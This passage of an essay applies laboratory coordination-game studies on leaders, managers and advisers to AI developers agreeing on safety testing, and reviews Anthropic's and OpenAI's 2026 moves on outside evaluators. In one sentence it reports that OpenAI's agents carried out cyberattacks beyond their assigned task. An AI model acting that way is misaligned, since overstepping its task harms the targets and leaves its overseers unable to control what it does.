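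The groups with leaders improved over the ten rounds, and by the end they earned about as much as leaderless groups of three. This is close to what we would expect from the confidence threshold, since a follower in a group of four has two other followers to worry about, the same number as a player in a leaderless group of three.

More encouragingly, some groups with leaders recovered after failing. Of the 48 groups with leaders, 37 had at least one round in which the minimum was 1. Twelve of those 37 later reached a minimum of 5 or more, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. None of the leaderless groups recovered that far. But ten of the 37 stayed at 1 for all ten rounds, and only three ever reached 7.

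Followers responded to a strong example. When the leader chose 7 in the first round, followers chose 5.17 on average, compared with 4.33 in groups of three without a leader. The example therefore seems to have done more than leave followers with one fewer player's choice to predict. But leaders chose 7 in only 162 of 480 rounds, and chose 1 in 116. Cartwright and colleagues attribute the limited success of leadership mainly to the leaders, though in some groups the minimum stayed at 1 even after leaders had chosen 7 several times.

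The leaders had reason to be cautious. A leader who chose 7 would do worse than by choosing 1 unless every follower chose at least 4. In the rounds where leaders chose 7, they earned about 0.73 on average, barely more than the 0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. Their followers earned about 0.88, so the followers received most of the gain from the leaders' example. In the University of Kent's *Workplace leaders need to set good example to inspire others* (2013), Cartwright says that a leader who works hard and is let down loses twice, and that organisations should therefore reward leaders for their own performance. A government that wanted one AI developer to lead by example could likewise pay part of that developer's testing costs, whatever its competitors did. The developer would then need less confidence that others would follow before committing itself.

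Volunteers were not significantly better than leaders picked at random. Cartwright and colleagues had expected them to be, because a player who believes in leading by example has a reason to go first. They suggest that many such players preferred to wait for someone else to take the risk. If so, a group loses little by appointing a leader instead of waiting for a volunteer.

Four is close to the number of leading AI developers, but it would be useful to know whether a leader's example can also work in larger groups. Cartwright and colleagues mention unfinished work by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch with groups of ten, in which one player, chosen for a high score on a reasoning test, led every round. Effort rose immediately, then stayed high if the players learned the group's minimum effort after each round and declined if they didn't.

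### Suggestions compared with examples

Leaders did considerably better in an experiment with 240 students at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Dallas. The students played a weakest-link game for 20 rounds in fixed groups of six, choosing contributions from 0 to 9. Eight groups had no leader. In 16 groups, a leader contributed first and the others saw the amount. In another 16, the leader privately suggested a contribution to each member before everyone chose at the same time. The leader was the member with the best score on a ten-question trivia quiz, and the others knew this.

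| | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 4.49 | $5.87 |
| Leader contributes first | 7.15 | $13.83 |
| Leader makes suggestions | 7.53 | $13.23 |

Both kinds of leader more than doubled earnings, so the groups' minimums must also have risen. Leaders who only had to talk started higher, suggesting 8.00 on average in the first round, while leaders who had to commit their own money contributed 6.60. Followers also contributed slightly more in the first round when they received suggestions, but the difference was marginally significant and later disappeared.

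It is a little surprising that suggestions did as well as examples, since only an example lets followers know one player's choice before making their own. With 16 groups of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Leaders may also have made more ambitious suggestions because they were not committed to following them, which could have offset the lack of commitment. The results are much better than those from Kent, possibly because each group kept the same leader throughout and had some reason to respect that person. However, the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure of the cause, and leaders have achieved little in harsher versions of the game.

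The same experimenters gave other students a game in which the reward depended on the group's average contribution, so that each player did best by contributing nothing. Neither kind of leader significantly changed average contributions, which were 6.14 without a leader, 6.67 when the leader went first and 6.63 when the leader made suggestions. Leaders who went first contributed 7.74, but their followers contributed only 6.35. This fits the idea that a leader can help people who want to match each other but can't do much about an incentive to free-ride. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each player got back five sixths of whatever they contributed, so contributions were high even without a leader and there was little room to raise them.

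### A manager outside the game

Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, studied a coordinator who makes no effort of its own but benefits when the others do. They set up experimental firms of four employees and a manager. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week and earned, in experimental pesetas,

200 − 5 · own effort + B · minimum effort,

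where B was a bonus rate between 6 and 15. The manager also earned more when the minimum rose, but a higher bonus left the manager with a smaller share of the proceeds. Employees learned the minimum effort but not one another's individual choices.

For the first ten rounds the computer held the bonus at 6, which makes the cost ratio 0.83. At that ratio, an employee needs to be 94 percent sure that each of the other three will raise their effort before raising their own. By the tenth round the minimum effort was zero in 77 of 86 firms. In most firms, a human manager then set the bonus for 20 rounds. Some managers could only set the bonus, while others could also write to their employees. In some firms the employees could write back to the manager, but they could never write to each other. A few firms had a computer manager that raised the bonus to 10.

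| Manager in rounds 11 to 30 | Firms | Average bonus | Average minimum effort | Cleveland | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no messages | 28 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Person, one-way messages | 27 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Person, two-way messages | 21 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 28.0 | 16.9 |
| Computer, no messages | 10 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |

Bonuses hardly differed among the human managers, so messages probably account for most of the differences between their firms. The computer's results look better than they are because its firms happened to start from a higher minimum. After Brandts and Cooper adjusted for this, the computer did no better than human managers who sent no messages.

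The evidence for one-way messages is weaker than it looks from the overall averages. They tripled the minimum in Cleveland but barely changed it in Barcelona, and the estimated effect across both cities was only marginally significant. Letting employees reply had a larger and more reliable effect. The most useful replies were advice on how to approach the other employees. One employee, whose manager had been setting bonuses in silence, wrote "Send us some messages.....". A coordinator may therefore do better if it hears from its followers before addressing them all.

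Brandts and Cooper had assistants sort the messages by content and estimated how each type affected minimum effort, accounting for the firm's two previous rounds. The managers who did best asked for a specific effort level, explained that everyone would earn more if all employees chose it, and implied that the bonus was generous. In a typical round, asking for effort raised the manager's profit by an estimated 33 percent, and drawing attention to the bonus raised it by about as much. Explaining the benefits added 19 percent, mostly the first time. Increasing the bonus by one peseta lowered profit by about 7 percent, because the extra effort was worth less to the manager than the extra pay. Managers chose their own words, so some of these differences may be due to the managers themselves rather than their messages.

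Employees did respond when the bonus went up, and a high bonus in the manager's first round had a lasting effect. But Brandts and Cooper think changes in the bonus worked mainly as another way to signal that it was time to try harder.

Some messages that seemed likely to help did little good, and others did harm. Promising a higher bonus next time in return for more effort now had no clear immediate effect. Criticism made recovery less likely when the minimum had just been zero. Long-term plans helped firms in that position but hurt firms that were already doing well, where managers tended to use them to claim a larger share of the earnings.

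In *It's What You Say, Not What you Pay*, the Barcelona School of Economics' summary of the 2007 version, Brandts compares the manager to a government whose economy suffers because its industries fail to coordinate. A regulator that wanted AI developers to test for longer would be in a similar position. On this evidence, it should ask for a specific number of months of testing and explain why every developer gains if they all comply. A general appeal for caution or a complaint about the slowest developer would be less effective.

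## What makes a leader credible

A coordinator that recommends seven months of testing instead of one is asking each developer to spend another $60 million. A developer has reason to do so only if it believes three things about the coordinator. First, the coordinator knows the situation, including how dangerous the new systems are and how much testing would help. Second, its interests won't lead it to mislead developers. Third, it will do what it says, which may mean finishing its own seven months of testing or paying a subsidy it has promised.

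Modest doubts about each of these add up. A developer that is 80 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, is only 51 percent sure of all three. At a cost ratio of 0.5, that confidence is barely enough to justify the testing, even if the developer has no doubts about the other followers.

The hardest belief to establish depends on the coordinator. A regulator doesn't compete with the developers, but it may know little about systems they haven't released. A leading developer knows more, but the others may suspect it of trying to slow them down.

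In *Leadership and Credibility in N-Person Coordination Games*, Wilson and Rhodes (1997) found that leaders were crucial in helping followers coordinate, but helped markedly less when followers were unsure what type of leader they had. Groups of four played a series of single-stage coordination games with one-sided signalling, in which the leader could send a signal to the followers but they couldn't reply. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, add that the leader's suggestions had less effect as it became more likely that the leader could gain by deceiving the followers. Single-stage games give a leader little chance to earn trust, so they probably show the effect of followers' doubts at its strongest.

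### When a leader gains more than its followers

Cooper and colleagues gave leaders many rounds in which to earn trust or lose it. They put 690 people at Florida State University into groups of five investors and one adviser. In each round, an investor could keep 7 points or invest them. Investing paid

n + θ,

where n was the number of people who invested and θ was the quality of the project, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. If all five invested, they gained when the quality was 3 or more, broke even at 2, and lost at 0 or 1. Nobody could gain by investing alone, and at a quality of 3 it took four investors just to break even.

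The adviser received an estimate of the quality, which was right 80 percent of the time, and then recommended investing or not. It earned 10 points if all five invested and 2 points otherwise, except at a quality of 0, when it earned 10 only if nobody invested. At a quality of 1, the adviser therefore wanted all five to invest even though each would lose a point. AI developers could have a similar conflict of interest. A company with a large lead in sales might know that extra testing would achieve little and still recommend it, because the delay would hurt its smaller rivals more.

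Investors can defend themselves by ignoring an adviser for a while after bad advice. Suppose the adviser's estimate is 1. If the investors trust the adviser, it gains about 7.4 points more on average by recommending investment than by advising against it. There is an 84 percent chance that the project will turn out bad for the investors. If they then ignored the adviser for one round, it would lose about 3.9 points on average, too little to deter it from recommending investment. If they ignored it for two rounds, it would lose about 7.5 points, just enough to deter it. The threat also hurts honest advisers, because investors can't tell a lie from a wrong estimate.

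Each group first played ten rounds without advice. The share of people investing fell from 51 to 25 percent, so most advisers started with a group that had already failed to coordinate. The table gives average earnings per round over the next 20 rounds.

| Condition | Groups | Adviser | Each investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 21 | 4.74 | 7.17 |
| Adviser can also report its estimate | 23 | 5.93 | 7.37 |
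| Investors see the estimate after the round | 21 | 4.78 | 7.19 |
| Estimate is right 90 percent of the time | 19 | 6.13 | 7.43 |
| Computer recommends investing at any estimate above 0 | 16 | 5.05 | 6.91 |
| Investors see the estimate before choosing | 15 | 5.79 | 7.83 |

Some of these differences are due to luck. The groups whose advisers could report an estimate had invested more from the start, and the groups in the last row happened to get better projects.

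Cooper and colleagues classified the 84 advisers in the first four conditions by the lowest estimate at which they recommended investing. Only 14 percent recommended it at every estimate above 0, which was in their immediate interest. Just over half were more cautious, and the rest followed no consistent rule. In groups with a poor history, advisers who waited for an estimate of at least 2 were more than twice as likely as the others to earn more than the median. Those who waited for a 3 or higher did less well.

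Advisers chose their own rules, so the successful ones may have differed in other ways. The computer adviser avoids this problem because it had to recommend investment whenever the estimate was above 0. It earned no more than human advisers after Cooper and colleagues adjusted for luck, and its investors averaged less than the 7 points they could have had by never investing. Investors followed 67 percent of its advice, compared with 80 percent in the basic version. But they knew a fixed rule produced the recommendations, and some may have distrusted it for that reason alone.

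After an adviser's recommendation to invest turned out badly, fewer people invested the next two times that adviser recommended it. By the third time, the effect had almost halved and was no longer statistically significant. But a bad record still hurt advisers when they moved, after the 20 rounds, to new groups that could see their history. Advisers who had never given bad advice then got an average of 4.08 people to invest when they recommended it, while those who had given bad advice at least twice got 2.92. The penalty remained when Cooper and colleagues counted only bad advice that resulted from misleadingly good estimates, so followers seem to hold honest mistakes against a leader too.

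Of the first three changes, only raising the accuracy of the estimate from 80 to 90 percent significantly increased earnings. In 43 percent of groups in the basic version, a recommendation to invest led at least four of the five investors, on average, to do so. That share was 68 percent with the more accurate estimate, 57 percent when investors could check the estimate afterwards, and 48 percent when the adviser could report it. With about 20 groups per condition, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits from openness, but it suggests that a coordinator should improve its knowledge of the facts before trying to prove its honesty.

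Investors who could see the estimate themselves followed advice as often as those who couldn't. Investors evidently also took the recommendation as a sign of what the others were likely to do, which influenced them separately from the three beliefs about the leader.

A safety coordinator would benefit from copying the cautious advisers. If it recommended seven months of testing for every release, including minor ones, developers would have less reason to listen when a release was dangerous. However, AI developers may never find out whether seven months were necessary, whereas the investors learned the quality of the project after every round. A system that causes no disaster looks the same whether testing prevented one or there was never any danger. That would make it harder for a good coordinator to build a reputation and easier for a self-interested one to keep its influence.

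How a leader is chosen also matters. Cooper and colleagues report that in an experiment by Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2015), the effect of communication depended partly on how the group appointed its leader, and elected leaders did better than randomly assigned ones. The volunteers at Kent did not do significantly better than leaders picked by the computer. An election shows that others are willing to have someone as their leader, which volunteering does not. AI developers might therefore listen more to a coordinator they had chosen together than to a company that had appointed itself.

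### Proving knowledge by spending money

A leader without a long record can try to prove its sincerity by going first. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2011), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, describe a 1998 model by Benjamin Hermalin in which a team shares what it produces and only the leader knows the return on effort. The leader wants the others to work hard whether the return is high or low, so they have little reason to believe its claim that the return is high. But if they see the leader working hard, they can infer that the return is high, because otherwise the effort would not be worthwhile for the leader.

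The same idea applies to the testing example. Suppose one of the five developers knows whether the danger is high, so that each month of shared testing is worth $20 million to each of them, or low, so that it is worth only $5 million. This developer would also gain $15 million if the others tested for seven months instead of one, because the delay would weaken its smaller rivals. If it only had to make a statement, it would therefore claim that the danger was high even when it was low. But suppose it has to complete the six extra months before the others do, at a cost of $60 million. If the danger is low, it gets back $30 million in avoided disasters and $15 million from its weakened rivals, so it loses money even if everyone follows. If the danger is high, it gets back $135 million. The others can therefore treat its testing as evidence of high danger.

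This proof stops working once a developer stands to gain more than $30 million from weakening its rivals, because testing would then be profitable even when the danger was low. A costly example is therefore most convincing when it comes from a developer that has little to gain from its competitors' delay.

Hermalin's other method is sacrifice, in which the leader makes payments to the followers. According to Cooper and colleagues, Meidinger and Villeval tested the model in 2002 and found that sacrifice worked better when the leader destroyed the money than when the followers received it. They also found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through the information it conveyed. People may work harder for a colleague who has worked hard for them. A company has less reason to reciprocate a competitor's efforts, so laboratory results on leading by example may be too optimistic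 about AI developers.

Followers usually have some information of their own, which may conflict with the leader's example. Economists study this with global games, which are coordination games where each player receives its own imperfect signal of how rewarding joint action would be. Kyriazis and Lou (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, add a leader that knows the true state and moves first. Each player either invests or earns nothing, and investing pays

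θ + (the proportion of the other players who invest) − 1.

With two followers and θ at 0.3, each of the three players earns 0.3 if everyone invests. If only one follower joins the leader, that follower loses 0.2. So if both followers knew θ exactly, they could both stay out even after the leader had invested, each expecting the other to stay out.

When the followers' own signals are noisy enough, that outcome no longer occurs. The leader invests whenever joint investment is worthwhile, and everyone follows. The followers infer from the leader's investment that θ is above zero. A follower with a discouraging signal can then attribute it to noise and expect the other follower to do the same. If the signals are very accurate, the followers learn little from the leader's investment, and the risk that they will fail to coordinate is greatest.

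The paper is a preliminary draft, and its model makes leading easier than the weakest-link game does because the reward depends on the proportion of players who invest instead of the lowest effort. The model also assumes that the leader and followers want the same outcome. Kyriazis and Lou mention an earlier model by Angeletos and colleagues in which interests conflicted and several equilibria remained possible after the leader's signal. Large AI developers run their own tests and probably have fairly good information, so a leader's example may persuade smaller developers more than it persuades the leader's closest rivals.

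### Sticking to a plan

A well-informed and sincere leader can still change its mind. Suppose a company announces seven months of testing, then gets reassuring results after three. The evidence may justify stopping early, but competitors who foresee this will doubt the original announcement.

Bolton and colleagues model this problem in four stages. The leader receives some information and announces a strategy. The followers, who have information of their own, decide how closely to follow it. The leader then learns more and chooses the final strategy. Finally, everyone receives a payoff that depends on how well the strategy fits the circumstances and how well the followers coordinated. The followers have already acted when the leader makes its final choice, so the leader cares only about fitting the strategy to the circumstances. The followers know this beforehand, so each tries to guess the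 leader's final strategy, and their guesses differ.

A resolute leader reduces the problem. Bolton and colleagues define resoluteness as giving one's own first judgement more weight than the evidence warrants. This makes the leader more likely to pursue a mistaken strategy, but they show that better coordination outweighs the harm as long as the leader isn't too stubborn. Resoluteness is most valuable when followers are about as well informed as the leader. It matters less when they know very little, because they follow anyway, or when they know a great deal, because they tend to reach the same conclusions. Leading AI developers may be close to the middle case.

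A resolute leader, however, learns less from its followers. In a version of the model where the leader can observe followers' actions, those who expect it to listen act on what they know, which informs the leader. If they expect to be ignored, they do what the leader announced, so it learns nothing from watching them and their expectation is confirmed. A resolute leader makes this second outcome more likely, and the loss is greatest when the followers have good information. Bolton and colleagues give the example of Howard Stringer, who as head of Sony rallied engineers, film studios and shops behind the Blu-ray disc. His determination helped them to commit, but it discouraged them from looking for something better and would have been expensive if Blu-ray had failed.

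A safety coordinator that refused to revise a seven-month recommendation might fail to take account of a new test that found the same faults in three months. It could limit the damage by consulting developers before announcing a figure and then keeping to it until the next round of releases. Consulting developers would fit Brandts and Cooper's finding that managers did better when employees could write back.

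Bolton and colleagues argue that a contract penalising a leader for changing course would not hold as a substitute for a stubborn leader, because once the followers have acted, the leader and its board would both want to amend it. A company that has only made a promise to itself can change it without anyone else's agreement.

### Anthropic as a would-be leader

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has long said that it wants to influence other developers by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development can succeed commercially and makes safety something companies compete on. Two decisions Anthropic made in 2026 changed how credible it was as a leader.

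In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the change was meant to avoid slowing development. Amodei's essay argues more generally for staying in the race, because a company that doesn't build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

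The change is understandable in a weakest-link game, where a developer that pauses alone makes a sacrifice without raising the minimum. But the change weakened the belief that Anthropic will do what it says. Competitors had reason to treat the pledge as fixed, and Anthropic removed it when keeping it might have begun to hurt the company. The narrower pledge may be easier to believe, because Anthropic would have less to lose by keeping it. It is also less useful to followers, because it doesn't apply when the race is close and they would most need an example.

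On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

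Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some saw the proposal as a marketing ploy before the company's stock market listing, while others thought it was sincere but far too weak. It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. American competitors have less reason to share this suspicion, but any of them might ask whether Anthropic would benefit from a slower race.

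Letting in outside evaluators answers such doubts better than another promise would. It works like Hermalin's costly example, because outside scrutiny should hurt a company that has been cutting corners more than one that hasn't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

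By December 2026, Anthropic had largely done what it promised in September. In mid-October it began giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public. This is evidence that Anthropic keeps its word, and it gives others a way to check the company's future promises. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic didn't choose its own evaluators. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI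 had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

A separate METR project, begun before Amodei's essay, shows the value and limits of an outsider's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because METR is independent and had access to Anthropic's data, its confirmation that progress was speeding up supports the belief that Anthropic knows the situation.

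METR was less reassuring about how Anthropic applied its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even an honest leader is a less reliable guide for other developers if it is slow to recognise that its models have crossed such a threshold.

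Competitors also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the companies Anthropic wants to persuade can't see most of its best evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement.

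The doubled pace is also hard to reconcile with the call to slow down. It doesn't break a promise, because Anthropic had committed only to admitting evaluators and had left limits on the pace of progress to a joint agreement. But slowing down first would take the most sacrifice of any way to prove that it believes its own warning, and the company has not done that. In his second essay on pacing, published in November, Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead by example, which encourages others to race too.

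Amodei describes another way his company's example spreads, which doesn't depend on competitors trusting it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety effort becomes more valuable to competitors because it helps them hire. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

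OpenAI had kept only part of its promise by December. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team may publicly explain the limits on its access, but it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes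 that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom it hasn't approved in advance. The programme gives outsiders more evidence about OpenAI than they had before, but November's terms fell short of September's promise, which is a reason to discount the company's next announcement until somebody has checked what it delivers.

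## What followers must expect of one another

Suppose all five developers believe that the coordinator understands the danger, has no reason to mislead them and keeps its promises. If it recommends seven months of testing, any of them could still sensibly stop after one, because the other six months would achieve nothing if a single competitor ignored the recommendation. So besides trusting the coordinator, each developer has to expect all the others to follow its recommendation.

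### How much uncertainty a leader removes

A visible first move removes one player from each follower's calculation, but a recommendation removes none. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, derive the difference from what followers believe after hearing from the leader. Let F be a follower's probability that any one player whose choice it can't see will choose high effort. The probability that all the others choose high effort is then

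F^(n−1) with a recommending leader, and F^(n−2) with a first-mover leader.

Following the recommendation is worthwhile only if this probability is at least c/a. If the leader making the recommendation is also a player, it counts among the n − 1, since it may not do what it recommends. If an outside body makes the recommendation, the n − 1 are the follower's competitors.

When the cost ratio is high, a first mover has only a small advantage over a recommending leader. With five players and a cost ratio of 5/6, F has to be at least 0.941 with a first mover and 0.955 with a recommending leader. Suppose each developer starts out 70 percent sure that any given competitor will be careful. The chance that all four are careful is then 24 percent, well short of the 83 percent required at this cost ratio. If one of the four has visibly finished seven months of testing, the chance rises to 34 percent.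 To make up the other 49 percentage points, the developer's confidence in each of the remaining three has to rise from 70 to 94 percent. Most of a leader's effect must therefore come from changing what followers expect of one another.

Dong and colleagues assume that an example raises F at least as much as a suggestion does, because the leader can't take back an example. They also assume that followers respond more strongly when the leader aims higher. Under these assumptions, neither kind of leader can lower the group's minimum effort, but either may fail to raise it.

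### Leaders in a harsher game

*Communication, leadership and coordination failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2017) reports the same economists' test of both kinds of leader, with 252 students at the University of Nottingham. Groups of four played with the payoffs that Brandts and Cooper had used before their managers could raise the bonus. Efforts again ran from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. Each player gained 6 points per unit of the group's minimum effort and lost 5 per unit of their own, a cost ratio of 5/6. A player who chose 0 was sure of 200 points. Choosing 40 risked all 200 for a gain of at most 40, because it earned 240 if everyone else also chose 40 and nothing if anybody chose 0.

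The computer randomly picked a leader, who kept the role for ten rounds. In some groups the leader recommended an effort by sending a single number, and in others the leader moved first. After each round, everyone saw all four efforts without names. Some groups had a leader for the first ten rounds and none for the next ten. Others played ten rounds before getting a leader, and by then nearly all of these groups had fallen to zero effort. Five groups never had a leader.

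| Groups | Number of groups | Groups with a minimum above zero after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New group, no leader | 35 | 3 |
| New group, recommending leader | 14 | 4 |
| New group, first-mover leader | 14 | 5 |
| Group already at zero, recommending leader | 14 | 0 |
| Group already at zero, first-mover leader | 13 | 0 |

Leaders helped new groups. About a third of the groups that started with a leader kept their minimum above zero, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that started without one. But the benefit depended on the leader staying. The minimum fell to zero in three of the nine successful groups in the first round without a leader, and only five groups were above zero at the end.

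Leaders couldn't rescue groups that had already failed. In the leader's first round, 48 of the 108 players in these groups raised their effort, but those who chose low effort earned more, and the others soon copied them. Players in groups that had a leader at some point earned an average of 191 points a round, compared with 183 in groups that never had one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and both figures are below the 200 points a player could guarantee by always choosing zero effort.

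The two kinds of leader produced similar results because followers responded more strongly to an example than to a suggestion, but first movers chose less than recommending leaders suggested. In the first round of the new groups, first movers chose 21 on average. Recommending leaders suggested 30 on average but also chose 21 themselves. In that round, followers were more likely to match the suggestion exactly (29 of 42) than the leaders who made it (8 of 14).

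A first mover can have good reason to choose a low number. Suppose a leader thinks its followers will choose 20 if it names 40, but 0 if it names anything less. A leader that only recommends a number can suggest 40, choose 20 and earn 220. A first mover would have to choose 40 itself to get the same response and would earn 120, so it does better by choosing 0 and earning 200.

### Why one refusal is enough

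Experimenters usually see only how followers respond to what their leader actually does. Dong and colleagues used the strategy method, in which each follower enters a response to every number the leader might pick, and the computer applies the one that matches the leader's choice. This let them work out what would have happened under a bolder leader. They also ran two sessions in which followers responded only to the number the leader had picked, and the results weren't significantly different.

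The two most common plans were to match the leader and to choose 0 whatever the leader did. In the groups that got a recommending leader after ten rounds without one, the share of followers who planned to choose 0 even if the leader suggested 40 rose from about 30 percent in the leader's first round to about 75 percent in the last.

If 30 percent of followers refuse, the chance that a follower's two peers are both willing is 49 percent. The chance that all three followers are willing, which the leader needs, is 34 percent. At these payoffs, both figures would have to be at least 83 percent. By the last round they were about 6 and 2 percent, and even these are overestimates because they count everyone who planned more than 0 as willing to choose 40.

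Followers in new groups were more willing to match the leader, but still not willing enough to make matching worthwhile. Dong and colleagues calculated a follower's expected earnings from matching the leader at each effort level. The highest for any level above 0 was 191.67 points, from matching a leader who chose 10. A follower who chooses 10 earns 210 points if the other two followers choose at least 10, and 150 if either chooses 0. An average of 191.67 therefore implies that both would follow about 69 percent of the time. That means roughly five in six followers (83 percent) were willing, but matching was worthwhile only if each was at least 91 percent likely to follow.

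At a cost ratio of 0.5, a likelihood of 71 percent would have been enough, so the same followers would have been worth joining. This may partly explain why leaders had more success at the University of Kent, where the cost ratio was 0.5.

One refusal also leads to others. If the leader and two followers choose 40 while the last player chooses 0, the first three earn nothing and the last earns 200. Anyone who expects that player to refuse again should also choose 0. In the groups with first-mover leaders, followers were more likely to plan to always choose 0 when more of the other players had just chosen 0. Followers' plans differed little between the new and older groups at first, but this reaction gradually widened the gap.

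Bolder leaders might have helped in some cases. In 22 of the 58 groups with a leader, a different choice by the leader in their first round would have raised the minimum. But leaders couldn't tell whether they were in one of those groups, and on average they would have earned most by choosing 0. Dong and colleagues mostly blame the followers, but accept that leaders who ignored their own suggestions gave followers a reason to ignore them too.

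The experiment was a hard test because the leaders had no special standing and could send only a number. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2015), using the same payoffs, found that leaders did raise effort when they could write whatever they liked. A leader who can explain why the others are likely to follow gives each follower more information about what the others will do than a number alone.

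### Credit and blame

People tend to overlook how much a leader's success depends on the number of followers. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Weber, Camerer, Rottenstreich and Knez had small and large groups play a coordination game at which small groups usually succeed and large ones usually fail. After two or three rounds, the experimenters picked one player at random to lead each group, and the leader gave a short speech about the benefits of coordinating. The speeches did little to help the large groups. The players nevertheless credited the leaders of small groups for succeeding and blamed the leaders of large groups for failing, even though the random choice gave them no reason to think that one set of leaders was more able than the other.

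AI developers could make the same mistake. If a coordinator failed with eight developers, they might replace it and expect the new one to do better, even though each developer would still have seven others to worry about. They might also expect a coordinator that succeeded with two developers to succeed with eight. A coordinator's record is therefore useful mainly for predicting how it would do with groups of similar size.

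A coordinator's reputation for being effective could be useful even if it is undeserved. If every developer thinks the coordinator is effective, and knows that the others think so too, each has some reason to expect the others to follow it. The experiment did not test this, and its results for large groups suggest that one persistent refusal would soon destroy such a reputation.

### Knowing that the others know

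Followers can rely on one another to follow a recommendation only if they think the others have heard it. Suppose a regulator writes privately to each of the five developers and recommends seven months. Each developer can only guess whether the others received the same letter. If the regulator tells each developer that all five were sent the letter, each knows that the others have the recommendation but may wonder whether the others know that it has one too.

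Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, describe these stages as depths of shared knowledge. At depth one, everyone knows a fact, and at depth two, everyone also knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge requires every further depth, without end, and people can't create it by exchanging messages that might get lost.

In their example, two hikers climb a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to sleep in the hut at the base if the weather turns bad. Each carries half of the equipment they would need at the top, so they have to end up in the same place. One sees a storm and texts the other, but the phone signal is unreliable. He can't be sure that she will go to the hut until she confirms. She can't be sure that he received her confirmation, so she needs a reply to it, and so on.

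No number of messages is enough to make it safe to go to the hut. Suppose some number were just enough. The hiker who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, and if it didn't, one message too few has arrived and going isn't safe. That hiker therefore can't safely go, so the number wasn't enough after all. The same argument applies to any other number.

People don't usually reason this far. Bolander and colleagues had 802 participants play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and the office. They do best if both go to the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. The penalty is large if they go to different places.

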